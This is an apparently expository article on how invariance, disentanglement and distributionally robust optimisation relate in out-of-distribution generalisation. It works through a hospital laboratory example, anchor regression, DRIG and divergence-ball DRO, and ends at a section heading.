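# How invariance, disentanglement and robust optimisation are formally related in out-of-distribution generalisation

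## Training and test distributions, and what a guarantee must state

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the problem of learning from data that follow some probability distributions and then predicting well on data that follow a different one. A hospital meets it when it trains a diagnostic model on its own patients and passes the model to another hospital, with other scanners and other patients. Ordinary statistical learning theory assumes that training and test examples come independently from one distribution, so that a large enough sample shows how well a predictor will do. That argument fails once the two distributions differ. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, a survey of the field, define the problem by two conditions: the test distribution differs from the training distribution, and it stays unknown during training. (When the learner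 does have some data from the test distribution, often without labels, the usual name is domain adaptation.)

Three families of methods address out-of-distribution generalisation. Disentanglement methods learn a representation whose separate parts correspond to separate hidden factors behind the data, such as the shape of an object and the light that falls on it. A representation is a function of the input on which the final predictor operates. Invariance methods look for a predictor whose relation to the target stays the same across several sources of data. Robust optimisation, which came out of operations research, minimises the worst error over a set of possible test distributions. In some cases, two of these families provably lead to the same predictor.

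An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital or a time period; many authors write "domain" instead. A predictor f turns an input X into a guess at a target Y, and its risk on a distribution P, written R(f; P), is its expected loss there. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default in machine learning, picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. An uncertainty set U is the set of test distributions against which one wants protection. The worst-case risk of f is its highest risk over U, and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) picks the predictor that makes this number smallest:

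minimise over f: the maximum, over P in U, of R(f; P).

In the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) measures success by worst-case risk over all possible environments, and warns against confusing this goal with the method of minimising the maximum risk over the training environments. That method is sensible to try, but robustness across the training environments does not in general carry over to environments encountered later.

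"Invariance" can mean that any of several quantities stays equal across environments: the conditional distribution of the target given some features, the best classifier on top of a representation, the risk, or the distribution of the features themselves. A method can satisfy one of these conditions while violating another, so the term always needs a qualifier.

### Why no method covers every shift

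For any two-class classifier, there is a test distribution in which every input has the label opposite to the classifier's output, so the classifier is always wrong. The worst-case error over all distributions is therefore 100% for every classifier, and minimising it cannot distinguish between classifiers.

Excluding test distributions that contradict the training data is not enough for a guarantee. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The rule "cat or dog" fits these photos perfectly, but so does "cat or dog, with the answer swapped if the pixel is yellow". A network can represent the two rules about equally easily, yet they give opposite answers on every photo with a yellow pixel. More photos with red pixels would not help, since the rules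 agree on all of them. Aaronson and colleagues trace the puzzle to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour "grue" in 1946. In their version, an object is grue if it is green until the start of 2030 and blue afterwards, so every emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green".

This obstacle differs from the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that all algorithms have the same error away from the training points when averaged over every possible labelling. As *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) explains, an assumption such as smoothness or sparsity ties seen points to unseen ones and removes the no-free-lunch obstacle within a distribution. But two candidate processes can both be smooth and sparse and still differ outside that distribution. The paper proves a limit on how reliably a learner can tell which of the two is the true process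 from in-distribution data alone, and the limit also applies to cross-validation. It holds only up to a certain sample size, whereas the no-free-lunch result holds at every size.

Unlabelled data from the test distribution do not guarantee success either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) consider three assumptions: the inputs look similar in training and test, some classifier in the chosen class does well on both, and the distribution of the label given the input is the same in both (covariate shift). They show that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks labelled test examples. They also show that reweighting training examples to resemble the test inputs, a popular remedy, can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even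 when the two tasks look identical from the data available to the learner.

Ahuja and colleagues gave an impossibility result for linear classification with several environments, which *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) restates. If any environment may appear at test, every deterministic algorithm fails, even if the features with a stable relation to the label are bounded and strictly separate the classes in training. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the stable features cover overlapping ranges in training and test. The 2022 paper describes this assumption as too strong and proposes a substitute.

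So a guarantee has to name the test distributions it covers. This set can be large and can include distributions far from the training data. Aaronson and colleagues prove such a guarantee for the case where the true rule and the learned rule each depend on at most k of n features. If the learned rule fits a sample of order (c + k log n)/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where c measures the complexity of the rules on any k features, then with high probability its error is at most ε on every test distribution that matches training on the features the two rules use. All other features may change arbitrarily. The match must include the features the learned rule uses, even if the true rule ignores them. The swapping rule in the photo example uses the pixel, so its guarantee doesn't cover a test set with yellow pixels.

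### The running example

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) uses a linear structural causal model in which the coefficients stay fixed and only the noise differs between environments. A shift intervention adds a new random term to one or more equations without changing the rest of them. The causal predictor uses only the target's direct causes, with their coefficients from the target's equation.

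The smallest useful case has two features. Let X₁, e and n be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = X₁ + e,

X₂ = Y + n + d.

One can read X₁ as a cause of an illness, Y as its severity, and X₂ as a laboratory reading that reflects the severity. The term d is an offset in the laboratory's instrument, independent of everything else, and its mean square s differs between hospitals. X₂ is then a spurious feature: it predicts Y in training, but its relation to Y can change. A linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂ makes the error

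Y − aX₁ − bX₂ = (1 − a − b)X₁ + (1 − b)e − bn − bd.

The four terms are independent and the first three have mean zero, so their mean squares add up to the risk under squared loss:

R(a, b; s) = (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b²(1 + s).

Suppose that we have plenty of training data, all from a hospital with s = 0. Setting a = 1 − b makes the first square zero and leaves (1 − b)² + b², which is smallest at b = 1/2. ERM therefore chooses a = b = 1/2, and the risk is 1/2. Without the offset, X₁ and X₂ are equally noisy measurements of Y with independent errors, so averaging them halves the error variance. The solution agrees with a calculation by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, whose first example reduces to this one when their variance parameter is 1.

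At a hospital with an offset, the ERM predictor's risk becomes 1/2 + s/4, which grows without limit as s increases. The causal predictor, a = 1 and b = 0, ignores the laboratory reading and has risk 1 for every s. Its risk is twice ERM's at s = 0 and equal to ERM's at s = 2. At s = 10, ERM's risk is 3.

If s can be arbitrarily large, every predictor with b ≠ 0 has infinite worst-case risk, and among those with b = 0 the causal predictor is best. Arjovsky's thesis gives a similar example in which the coefficient from Y to X₂ varies. Any multiple of X₁ has finite worst-case risk there, and coefficient one gives the lowest, although the thesis describes X₁ with coefficient one as the only linear predictor with finite worst-case risk. That would be true only if environments could also change X₁, as they can in the version in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

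The causal predictor protects against shifts, but Shen and colleagues call it conservative for data with only moderate shifts. Anchor regression and DRIG, Shen and colleagues' own method, compute predictors between the two extremes that are robust to shifts up to a chosen size.

### Three forms of guarantee

If nine hospitals in ten have s = 0 and one in ten has s = 10, ERM has risk 1/2 in the first group and 3 in the second, for an average of 0.75. The causal predictor has risk 1 in every hospital. Which predictor is better depends on whether the guarantee should cover average risk or worst-case risk across hospitals.

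A worst-case guarantee covers every distribution in a named uncertainty set. With both kinds of hospital in the set, the causal predictor has the lower worst-case risk, 1 against 3. If the test distribution belongs to the set, its risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk. Liu and colleagues remark that it then remains to prove that a finite sample suffices to find the minimiser. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of set. The set may be a ball, containing all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, or it may follow from a causal model, like the set of all offsets with s ≤ 10. Shen and colleagues object that balls ignore the direction of a shift, so a ball wide enough to include one distant hospital also contains a great many distributions that no hospital resembles. Arjovsky objects that the hardest environment dominates any maximum, so two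 predictors that do equally well there get the same score even if one is plainly worse on an easier environment.

A population guarantee treats environments as random draws from a distribution over environments, called a meta-distribution, and covers the next draw. ERM has the lower average risk here, 0.75 against 1, provided it learned the predictor above. If it had trained on many hospitals from this population, its average risk would have been at most 0.75. Arjovsky notes that ERM is essentially the best available method for average risk when training and test environments come from the same population and nothing else is known. Both conditions are hard to meet, because training sets often contain only a few environments, not sampled at random, and a good deal of structure is usually known.

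Instead of average risk, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) targets a risk level that a new environment stays within with a chosen probability. At 90%, that level is 1/2 for ERM in the hospital example, because the bad tenth of hospitals no longer counts. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) combines the population and worst-case views by learning an uncertainty set and bounding the probability that a new distribution from the population falls inside it. Widening the set raises this probability and makes the solution more conservative. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) addresses how many environments a learner must see, which is a separate question from how many patients it must see per hospital.

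A distance-based guarantee concerns one test distribution and depends on how far it lies from training. The classic result is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it reads, for every classifier h in a class H:

test error of h ≤ training error of h + ½D + λ.

Here λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in H achieves, and h* is the classifier that achieves it. D is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on training inputs and how often it disagrees on test inputs. The proof takes three steps. First, the test error of h is at most the rate at which h and h* disagree on test inputs, plus the test error of h*. Second, by the definition of D, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on training inputs by at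 most ½D. Third, their disagreement rate on training inputs is at most the training error of h plus the training error of h*. The training and test errors of h* add up to λ.

A learner can estimate D from unlabelled training and test inputs, essentially by training a classifier to tell them apart. λ depends on test labels, so the learner has to assume that it is small. The bound can also be useless when the task is easy. In the photo example, one pixel can be enough to give D its maximum value, as Aaronson and colleagues point out.

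More recent bounds also compare methods. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, measure the shift by Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. They bound ERM's excess loss on the test distribution by a constant times this distance, plus terms that do not depend on it, and give an example in which the linear growth is unavoidable. For DRO over a Wasserstein ball, the bound replaces this distance with the distance from the edge of the ball to the test distribution, but adds a penalty that grows with the ball's radius.

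In the running example, the formula 1/2 + s/4 is an exact guarantee of this kind. The mean square of X₂ is 3 + s, so a new hospital can estimate s from its laboratory readings without any diagnoses. It can then choose ERM's predictor if s is below 2 and the causal predictor if s is above 2. This works only if nothing but the offset has changed, which the hospital cannot confirm from the readings.

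### How the survey groups the methods, and which links it proves

Liu and colleagues sort methods by the stage of learning at which they act. Unsupervised representation learning, which includes disentanglement, takes place before any labels are used. Supervised model learning includes causal methods, the various forms of invariance, and stable learning, which reweights examples from a single environment to make the features nearly independent of one another. Optimisation covers DRO and its variants, which change the objective without restricting the form of the model.

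The survey's section on theoretical connections makes two links, both involving causality, and one is between causality and DRO. In a linear structural causal model, suppose the uncertainty set contains every shift intervention, of any size, on every variable except the target. The worst-case risk is then infinite for all coefficients except the causal ones, for which it equals the variance of the target's own noise (the constant risk of 1 in the running example). DRO over this set therefore returns the causal predictor. The same holds for interventions that set the features to fixed values instead of shifting them.

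The other link is between stable learning and causality. Stable learning algorithms can identify a smallest set of features that predicts the target's mean as well as all the features do. Under covariate shift, this set is the best one to use for common losses. It is also a subset of the target's Markov boundary, a set of variables that causal discovery methods are also used to find.

Disentanglement has no formal place in these connections, and the evidence the survey discusses is mixed. One group found that disentangled representations failed to extrapolate to unseen data, while others reported some success in experiments. Lachapelle and colleagues proved a benefit when the predictors on top of the representation are sparse. A theorem that connects disentanglement to worst-case risk must also address identifiability, which is whether the data determine the hidden factors.

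## Anchor regression and DRIG: an invariance penalty that equals a worst-case risk

### Unlimited shifts

DRO over unlimited shifts of all features returns the causal predictor in a linear structural causal model, and the proof is short. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, use a model in which the target has the form

Y = β · X + ξ.

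Here X is the vector of features, β is the vector of causal coefficients, and ξ is the target's noise. The coefficient is zero for every feature that is not a direct cause of the target. An intervention on the features changes the distribution of X, but not β or the distribution of ξ. The noise may be correlated with X, because hidden variables may affect both. This form also allows features that the target causes. In the running example, X₂ = X₁ + e + n + d, so one can treat e as a hidden variable that affects both X₂ and Y.

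A predictor with coefficients b makes the error (β − b) · X + ξ, and its risk is

E[((β − b) · X)²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ (β − b) · X].

For b = β only the middle term remains, and it is the same in every environment. For any other b, call the first term q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at least −2√q √E[ξ²], so the risk is at least (√q − √E[ξ²])². If shifts in all features can be arbitrarily large, so can q, and the worst-case risk is infinite for every coefficient vector except the causal one, β.

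Christiansen and colleagues' condition for a unique solution is that the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ], the matrix of the features' mean squares and mean products, has no upper bound over the interventions in the uncertainty set. The set must therefore contain interventions that spread the features arbitrarily widely in all directions at once. The set of all shifts on all features satisfies this condition, but the running example does not, because only X₂ shifts. Every predictor aX₁ therefore has a finite worst-case risk, and the causal value a = 1 minimises this risk only because X₁ is uncorrelated with e. If a hidden common cause gave X₁ and e a covariance of 1/2, the best value would be a = 3/2, with risk 0.75, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

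One can also use the theorem in reverse, to characterise the causal coefficients as the ones that minimise a worst-case risk. Bühlmann's *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) recommends this view because it may ease some of the difficulties of searching for a causal graph. Meinshausen's *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (2018) takes its title from the same view.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming strong shifts. They assume that the conditional distribution of Y given some subset S of the features is the same in all environments. Regression on S then minimises the worst-case risk over an uncertainty set of all test distributions that preserve this conditional distribution, subject to a technical condition on densities.

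The proof starts with any distribution Q in the set and constructs a second distribution P, also in the set. Under P, Y and the features in S have the same joint distribution as under Q, but the other features are independent of them. Those other features therefore carry no information about Y under P, so no predictor has lower risk under P than regression on S, whose risk is the same under P and Q. It follows that no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than regression on S. The argument does not require linearity, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give it for all continuous functions.

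The subset S need not consist of direct causes, although the direct causes of Y qualify if the environments differ only by interventions on variables other than Y. We can use the training data to check whether the conditional distribution was the same in past environments, but not whether it will stay the same at test time. That has to be assumed, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call the assumption strong but necessary for any nontrivial result.

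Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested the idea on yeast, using 160 measurements of unmodified cells and 1,479 measurements of cells that each lacked one gene. The task was to predict one gene's activity from that of other genes in cells lacking a gene that had been present throughout training. Ordinary regression on the pooled data did well in the 39 problems where the missing gene was a cause of the target, but badly in the 269 where it was strongly correlated with the target without being a cause. Regression on an automatically chosen invariant subset of genes gave reasonable errors in both groups. On a standard dataset of schools, it did no better than pooled regression, which the researchers attribute to small differences between the environments.

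### Nonlinear models

For nonlinear functions, Christiansen and colleagues require a particular kind of intervention instead of strong interventions. They call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes the features independent of the hidden variables, as a randomised experiment does. If the uncertainty set contains at least one such intervention, the last term of the risk formula is zero under that intervention, so every function has risk at least E[ξ²] there. The causal function has exactly this risk under every intervention in the set, so no function has a lower worst-case risk. This result does not require large shifts, but other functions may have the same worst-case risk.

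A learner must also be able to find the causal function from the training data. If the test features stay within the range of the training features, the training distribution need only determine the function on that range. If they leave it, the chosen class of functions must determine how a function continues outside, for example as a straight line. The class of all continuous functions gives no guarantee, because for any candidate function and any number c, some model reproduces the training distribution exactly but gives the candidate a worst-case risk at least c above the best possible.

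A limit on the slope gives a partial guarantee. Suppose no function in the class is steeper than K, all test features lie within δ of the training range, and the set of interventions contains a confounding-removing intervention. Then any function in the class that agrees with the causal function on the training range has a worst-case risk at most 4δ²K² + 4δK√E[ξ²] above the best possible.

### Bounded shifts in the running example

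Now let the uncertainty set contain only the offsets with mean square at most s. The risk in the running example, (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b²(1 + s), increases with s, so the largest allowed offset is always the worst. Setting a = 1 − b removes the first square, and the derivative of the rest is zero at

b = 1/(2 + s), with worst-case risk (1 + s)/(2 + s).

At s = 0 this is the ERM predictor, and as s grows it approaches the causal predictor.

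Christiansen and colleagues describe in general terms what can go wrong when the chosen bound is too small. A predictor that minimises worst-case risk over one set of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal predictor's on any smaller set, but it can do worse than the causal predictor on a larger one. The running example leaves some room for error, since the predictor designed for offsets up to s₀ has risk below 1 until the offset reaches 2s₀ + 2, which is more than twice s₀.

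This calculation used the model's equations, which a learning algorithm does not have. Anchor regression and DRIG find the same predictor from data by penalising differences between training environments.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use an observed variable A that nothing else in the system influences, such as the hospital that a patient attends. They call it an anchor. The learner needs it only in training. Let r = Y − b · X be the error of a linear predictor. Its conditional mean E[r | A] is the part of the error that the anchor predicts, which in this example is the average error in each hospital. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

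E[(r − E[r | A])²] + γ E[(E[r | A])²].

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary risk, so the result is least squares on the pooled data. With γ = 0, differences in average error between hospitals are not penalised. Values above 1 penalise them more than ordinary risk does. As γ goes to infinity, the average error goes to zero in every hospital, if some predictor can achieve this. If the limiting predictor is unique, it is the two-stage least squares solution, which economists use to estimate causal effects.

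To compute the estimator for a categorical anchor, one multiplies the hospital means of all variables by √γ, leaves each patient's deviation from the hospital mean unchanged, and runs least squares on the result.

The guarantee assumes a linear structural causal model. Each anchor contributes a term to the equations it acts on, which may be those of the features, the target or hidden variables. One can collect these terms in a vector MA, where M is a fixed matrix. At test, some other vector v that is uncorrelated with the noise replaces MA, while all coefficients and the noise distribution stay the same. The uncertainty set contains every v with

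E[vvᵀ] ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

The sign ≼ means that for every vector w, the mean square of w · v is at most γ times the mean square of w · MA. So the set allows shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and γ limits their size. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that for every b, the anchor regression objective equals the worst-case risk over this set, so the same b minimises both.

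To see why, we can solve the model's equations, so that every variable becomes a linear combination of noise ε and anchor terms MA. The training error is then w · (ε + MA), for some vector w that depends on b. Its conditional mean given the anchor is w · MA, and the remainder is w · ε. The test error is w · (ε + v). Because v is uncorrelated with the noise, the test risk is the mean square of w · ε plus the mean square of w · v. The second term is at most γ times the mean square of w · MA, and v = √γ MA reaches this limit. The worst-case risk is therefore the mean square of w · ε plus γ times the mean square of w · MA, which is the objective of anchor regression. Whichever predictor one uses, the worst test environment looks like the training data with every anchor term multiplied by √γ.

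In the running example, let two hospitals of equal size supply the training data. One laboratory reads √2 too high and the other √2 too low, so the offset has mean square 2. The average error is −b√2 in one hospital and b√2 in the other, and the objective becomes

(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b² + γ · 2b².

This is the risk at a hospital whose offset has mean square 2γ. With γ = 4, the guarantee covers offsets with mean square up to s = 8, and the solution is b = 1/(2 + 8) = 0.1.

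Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with a hidden common cause H. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X = A + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise, where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1. Least squares gives 5/3, because X carries information about H, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 9/7. If a constant shift of 1.8 replaces A, the risk is 5 for the causal coefficient, 4.66 for least squares and 4.28 for anchor regression. The anchor regression coefficient minimises the worst-case risk over shifts of absolute size up to √5, or about 2.24.

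Bühlmann explains that the distribution of a predictor's errors is invariant to all shifts in the directions of the anchor if and only if the errors are uncorrelated with the anchor in training. Anchor regression with a finite γ penalises this correlation but does not force it to zero, and the theorem gives the resulting worst-case risk.

The result requires linearity. Christiansen and colleagues show that if the anchor can influence the features through any continuous function, no such guarantee is possible when the anchor takes test values outside its training range, even if the target depends linearly on the features. If there are also hidden common causes, every predictor except the causal one can be arbitrarily bad.

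### DRIG

Anchor regression uses only differences in means. Suppose the laboratory offset averages zero in both hospitals, but has mean square 0 in one and 2 in the other. Every linear predictor then has average error zero in both hospitals, so the anchor penalty vanishes and γ has no effect. With equally many patients from each hospital, anchor regression returns the pooled least-squares predictor, b = 1/3, whose risk at s = 8 is 1.44.

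Shen and colleagues designed Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG) to use such differences in variance as well. One training environment serves as the reference. Write R₀(b) for the risk there, Rₑ(b) for the risk in environment e, and ωₑ for non-negative weights that add up to 1. DRIG minimises

R₀(b) + γ Σₑ ωₑ (Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)).

The penalty is the weighted excess risk over the reference environment. Setting γ = 0 gives least squares on the reference data alone, and γ = 1 gives least squares on the pooled data.

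The model is again a linear structural causal model, and its coefficients must be the same in all environments, including the test environment. The noise may change freely, subject to one condition on the training data. Let Sₑ be the matrix of mean squares and mean products of the noise terms in environment e. The reference matrix S₀ must satisfy S₀ ≼ Sₑ for every e, so the noise is smallest in the reference environment in every direction. One can check this from the data, since it is equivalent to the same inequality for the observed features and target. Under this condition, the DRIG objective equals the worst-case risk over all test environments in which the matrix of noise mean squares and products is at most

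S₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ (Sₑ − S₀).

The proof resembles the one for anchor regression but does not split the noise into two parts. The error is w · v, where v is now all the noise at test time. The mean squared error, wᵀE[vvᵀ]w, is largest when E[vvᵀ] equals the upper limit of the set. Since the risk Rₑ in each training environment e is wᵀSₑw, substituting this limit gives R₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ (Rₑ − R₀).

In the running example, take the hospital with s = 0 as the reference and give all the weight to the hospital with s = 2. The two risks differ only in the term b²(1 + s), so the excess risk is 2b². With γ = 4 the objective is

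(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b² + 4 · 2b² = (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + 9b²,

which is the risk at a hospital with s = 8. The solution is b = 0.1 and a = 0.9. Its risk is 0.90 at s = 8 and 0.82 at s = 0. Here are the solutions for several values of γ, with their risks at four hospitals:

| γ | a | b | Risk at s = 0 | Risk at s = 2 | Risk at s = 8 | Risk at s = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
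| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Group DRO, which minimises the higher of the two training hospitals' risks, gives the same predictor here as γ = 1. The hospital with s = 2 always has the higher risk, so the method fits that hospital alone. Group DRO has no parameter for extending the protection to shifts larger than those in training.

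If the environments differ only in their means and the anchor term is zero in the reference environment, DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective. If the variances differ too, DRIG can protect against shifts in more directions than anchor regression can. With two training environments, anchor regression protects against at most a two-dimensional space of shifts, however many features there are. DRIG protects against shifts in every direction if the noise in the second environment is larger in every direction. Neither method protects against larger shifts in a direction in which the training environments do not differ.

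Shen and colleagues conclude that DRIG covers at least as much as anchor regression, but this depends on having a suitable reference. In the earlier example, one laboratory reads √2 too high and the other √2 too low. Their offsets have the same mean square, so the two risks are equal for every predictor and the DRIG penalty is zero, whereas anchor regression penalises the difference in offsets. Subtracting one laboratory's means from all the data solves the problem, because that laboratory then has offset zero and can serve as the reference.

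The requirement of fixed coefficients also excludes some plausible changes. If a hospital buys an instrument that responds twice as strongly to illness severity, the coefficient from Y to X₂ changes, and the theorem does not apply. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) note in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* that causality-based methods had guarantees for shifts of limited size only in linear settings. They address this gap with learned representations.

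### Why a large γ need not give the causal predictor

In the running example, DRIG approaches the causal predictor as γ grows. That depends on the laboratory being the only thing that changes. Suppose that illness in the second hospital also varies more, for reasons that X₁ does not record. Then Y = X₁ + e + u, where the new term u has mean zero and mean square t and is independent of everything else. The excess risk becomes

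(1 − b)²t + b²s.

As γ grows, the best b approaches t/(s + t), which minimises the excess risk. With s = 2 and t = 1, the limit is b = 1/3 and a = 2/3. The laboratory reading is useful despite its offset because it reflects u, which X₁ does not. If γ multiplies both shifts, the causal predictor's risk rises by γ and the limiting predictor's by only 2γ/3.

The same thing happens in general. For large γ, the method in effect regresses the shift in the target on the shifts in the features. If the shifts act only on the features, each shift in the target equals the causal coefficients times the shifts in the features, so the regression recovers those coefficients. A shift that acts directly on the target breaks this relation whenever the target also acts on some feature. A shift in a hidden common cause of the features and the target also breaks it, because it moves both. Shen and colleagues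 give a formula for the resulting bias and show that the method recovers the causal coefficients if the shifts reach all the features, in linearly independent directions, and do not act on the target or the hidden variables.

The causal predictor is also less robust in such cases. In a simulation, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted a hidden common cause by varying amounts, and the causal coefficient did worse than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every size of shift. This is consistent with the theorem about unlimited shifts, which covers only interventions on the features.

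To check whether the choice of γ matters in anchor regression, one can compare the coefficients at γ = 0 with their limit as γ grows. If they are the same, every γ in between gives those coefficients too. If some predictor also has average error zero at every value of the anchor, the risk is then the same under all shifts in the directions of the anchor. The coefficients are also causal effects if the model has no feedback loops, an anchor acts on each feature, and no correlations cancel by coincidence.

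### Choosing γ

The training data determine the directions of the uncertainty set, but the analyst has to choose its size. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes γ as a multiple of the heterogeneity observed in training. Setting γ = 4, for example, prepares the model for shifts whose mean square is four times that of the shifts in the training data, so their typical size is twice as large.

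Bühlmann suggests either fixing γ in advance, based on the shifts one expects, or holding out one or more environments at a time and choosing the γ with the lowest worst-case error on them. The second method can only test shifts about as large as those in the training environments, but a large γ is meant to protect against larger ones.

Anchor regression also allows γ to be chosen from a probability level, without a causal model. If the features, target and anchor are jointly Gaussian, the objective equals a quantile of the risk across values of the anchor. For the 95% quantile, γ ≈ 3.84, which is the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The worst-case risk at this γ is then also an upper bound on the risk for 95% of anchor values, provided that they come from the same population as in training.

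Data from the test environment also help. DRIG-A, a variant of DRIG, chooses γ and the weights so that the upper limit of the uncertainty set matches the mean squares and products in the test data as closely as possible. It works with or without labels.

### Gene experiments and hospital data

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on single-cell data that Replogle and colleagues published in 2022. Biologists had used CRISPR to perturb one gene at a time and measured gene activity in each cell. Shen and colleagues took the data for RPE1, a human cell line, and kept the 10 genes with the highest expression, using one as the target and the other nine as features.

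The training data consist of a reference environment of 11,485 unperturbed cells and 10 other environments of 100 to 500 cells each. The experimenters perturbed a different one of the 10 genes in each of these 10 environments. The test environments come from perturbations of hundreds of other genes, which the predictor does not observe. These hidden genes can influence both the features and the target, so the causal predictor has no guarantee in the test environments. Shen and colleagues evaluated the methods on the 50 test environments where least squares on the unperturbed cells did worst.

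DRIG's highest error over the 50 environments fell as γ increased and changed little beyond γ = 5. Anchor regression showed the same pattern with generally higher errors, which suggests that the perturbations change variances as well as means. Group DRO did worse than both. With a small labelled sample from the 50 pooled environments, DRIG-A had lower error than all methods that used only the training data. DRIG-A+, an extension with more parameters, did better still. It also beat least squares fitted to the labelled sample, although its advantage over least squares shrank as the sample grew.

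Shen and colleagues chose the test environments in which least squares failed most, which exaggerates DRIG's advantage over it. The comparison among DRIG, anchor regression and group DRO is fairer, because the selection did not depend on their errors. The results support DRIG as a practical method, but they do not test the theorem, because the design does not ensure that perturbing a hidden gene produces a shift inside the uncertainty set.

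A second experiment used 31 features to predict patients' average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care. The training data covered 784 patients in four regions of the United States, and the test data covered 67 patients at a medical centre in Boston. DRIG had lower error than pooled least squares, but anchor regression and group DRO did not. No region met the condition for a reference environment, so the main theorem does not apply, although Shen and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker condition. One test environment with 67 patients also gives little information about worst-case risk.

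*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) reuses the gene experiment and adds a second penalty to DRIG. The method reweights the cells within each environment according to the predicted value and penalises predictors whose mean squared error changes under this reweighting. The combined method had the lowest worst-case error in most settings. The DRIG penalty protects against changes in the noise of the structural equations, and the new penalty protects against changes in how often each predicted value occurs.

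## Robustness to every distribution within a fixed distance

Anchor regression and DRIG use several environments to learn the directions in which the data can shift. With a single training distribution and no causal model, the usual uncertainty set is a ball of radius r around the training distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the first DRO problem to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so such a set contains implausible distributions however much data the seller collects. A ball avoids this because it shrinks to the training distribution as r goes to zero. The ball's properties depend on how distance is measured, and the two common choices are f-divergences and Wasserstein distance.

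### Divergence balls penalise the variance of the loss

An f-divergence measures how unevenly one must reweight the training distribution P to obtain another distribution Q. It equals E_P[f(w)], where w is the ratio of the density of Q to that of P and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(w) = w log w gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence. Both are infinite if Q assigns probability where P has none, so a ball around the empirical distribution of a finite sample contains only reweightings of the observed examples.

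To find the worst-case risk, one maximises E_P[wℓ], where ℓ is the loss, over non-negative weights with E_P[w] = 1 and E_P[f(w)] ≤ r. With a multiplier μ for the first constraint and λ ≥ 0 for the second, the maximisation splits into a separate problem for each data point. Under mild conditions, the worst-case risk equals

minimum over μ and λ ≥ 0 of: μ + λr + E_P[λ f\*((ℓ − μ)/λ)],

where f\*(t) is the maximum of tw − f(w) over w ≥ 0. This is the dual problem. It replaces a search over distributions with a search over two numbers, which one can carry out while fitting the predictor. For the KL divergence, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), so they grow exponentially with the loss.

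The χ²-divergence shows most directly what the ball penalises. Write w = 1 + u, so that u has mean zero and mean square at most r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_P[wℓ] = E_P[ℓ] + E_P[u(ℓ − E_P[ℓ])] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + √r · (standard deviation of ℓ).

Equality holds when u is proportional to ℓ − E_P[ℓ], provided no weight becomes negative. Duchi and Namkoong (2016) use this argument for a finite sample in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. For other smooth f-divergences and bounded losses, Kuhn and colleagues prove the same formula to leading order as r goes to zero, up to a constant factor (for the KL divergence, √(2r) replaces √r).

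Minimising the average loss plus its standard deviation is generally a non-convex problem, even when the loss is convex. The worst-case risk is convex whenever the loss is, which makes it a practical substitute. It also penalises only unusually high losses, as *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) points out, whereas a variance penalty also penalises unusually low ones.

### Wasserstein balls penalise gradients and norms

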